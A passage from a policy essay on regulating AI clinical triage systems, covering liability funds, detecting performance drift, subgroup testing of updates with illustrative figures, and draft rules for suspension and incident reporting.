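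Cicero replies that the cap encourages companies to enter the market while keeping them accountable for negligence, and that patients with no doctor may benefit. But the cap applies during the provisional period, when least is known about the system's errors. A state that wants to reduce the risk for new companies could instead compensate injured patients from a fund, financed by a levy on every company. A service with a million contacts a year that injured 20 people, at an average cost of $500,000, would need a levy of $10 per contact (these figures are also invented). The company's costs would be predictable, and injured patients would not have to bear part of the cost of its trial.

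### Finding out that performance has changed

These bodies can act on a decline in a system's performance only if someone notices it. Random sampling, which Utah's prescribing pilot will rely on once the system works alone, is weak at finding rare errors. In the earlier triage example, the system told 8,260 people to wait, and 15 of them had emergencies. A reviewer who read a random 10 per cent of those cases would have about a 1 in 5 chance of finding none of the 15. At 5 per cent, the chance would be nearly 1 in 2. The operator should therefore review cases that fell just below the threshold as well as those it finds by tracing bad outcomes.

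Drift can begin without any change to the software. The University of Michigan's hospital used a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the health-records company Epic. In April 2020 the hospital switched it off because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the system was raising false alerts. Researchers there later reported that, in a study of earlier patients, the system had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Bergman concludes that a hospital must test a system on its own patients, however good the developer's figures look.

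Missed emergencies accumulate too slowly to give early warning. If 10,000 people contact the triage service each month, it should miss about 15 emergencies, but chance alone could produce anything from 8 to 23. A rise to 24 would be hard to distinguish from chance for a month or two. The number of alarms reveals a change sooner. The service should raise about 406 a week, and a fall of a fifth, to 325, would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The operator should investigate such a fall immediately, although the reason may be that fewer sick people called that week, not that the system had become worse.

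### An update that helps most patients

Each update needs its own test, because it can improve the average result while making results worse for some patients. In an example with invented figures, a developer runs the old and new versions of a triage system on the same 1,000 stored emergency cases, and both versions raise the same number of false alarms.

| Age | Emergencies | Old version misses | New version misses |
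|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 900 | 45 | 27 |
| 80 and over | 100 | 5 | 11 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 38 |

The update raises overall sensitivity from 95 to 96.2 per cent, so it passes any test based on the average, but it more than doubles the miss rate among the oldest patients.

The developer may fairly answer that the difference between 11 misses and 5 could be due to chance. Suppose the new version catches 2 older patients whom the old one missed, but misses 8 whom the old one caught. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11 per cent of the time. Testing 400 older patients would probably settle the question, since the same ratio in a larger sample, 32 to 8, would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. Until then, older patients should not bear the risk that comes from the developer's small sample.

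The operator could keep the old version for people aged 80 and over and use the new one for everyone else. It would then miss 32 emergencies in the stored cases, fewer than with either version alone. If it cannot run both, a nurse could speak to every older patient whom the new version tells to wait. An operator that installed the update for everyone would struggle to defend itself against a claim by the family of an 84-year-old whom the old version would have sent to hospital. In an American product liability claim, the family could also cite the old version as the safer alternative design.

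Age groups are easy to check because everyone expects them to matter. To find less obvious problems, clinicians should read every case that the old version caught and the new one missed. If the new version also misses 6 younger patients whom the old one caught, that makes 14 cases, which a panel could read in an afternoon. The panel might discover that most of these patients had described a fall, and that nobody had thought to set a limit for that group.

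The FDA already allows developers to submit a plan for future changes along with their application. If the agency accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed test procedures. The plan should include results for each group of patients and a review of the newly missed cases.

### Suspension, reporting and revision

Suspending a system can also harm patients. If a clinic has dismissed its triage nurses, switching off the software may leave nobody to triage patients. The operator needs a fallback plan before it starts using the system. The suspension should cover only the affected task or patient group where that is safe.

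Incidents have to be reported sooner than annual reviews allow. Within 10 working days, American hospitals must report deaths linked to medical devices to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries at least to the manufacturer. This rule does not cover software that is not a medical device. The Cicero draft defines reportable events broadly, including failures to escalate and serious near misses, but sets no deadline. Iowa's bill called for companies to report such events in their annual performance reports, so the regulator might not learn of a death in January until the following year.

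> Before releasing an update, the developer must test it and the version it replaces on the same cases and report the results for every group in the error limits. Clinicians must review each serious case that only the new version missed. If the update appears to perform worse for any group, the operator must not let it act for that group without a clinician's review until a larger test shows that it meets the limit and is not worse than the old version by more than [the agreed margin]. The operator must check the number of alarms and the amount of missing data every [week] and, within [3] working days, investigate any unexplained change of more than [15] per cent. It must suspend the affected use if the system exceeds an error limit or misses [two] red-flag cases for the same reason, and it must keep a tested plan for treating patients without the system. It must report a death or serious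 injury to the developer and regulator within [10] working days. A developer that confirms a repeatable fault must warn every operator within [2] working days.

The limits also need revision, at a fixed interval of perhaps [two] years and sooner after a major new trial or guideline change. The regulator should need the same vote to tighten a limit as to relax one. It should also keep the original measurements of ordinary care. If nurses lose skill because software does most of their triage, a limit based on their current performance would become easier to meet with each revision.
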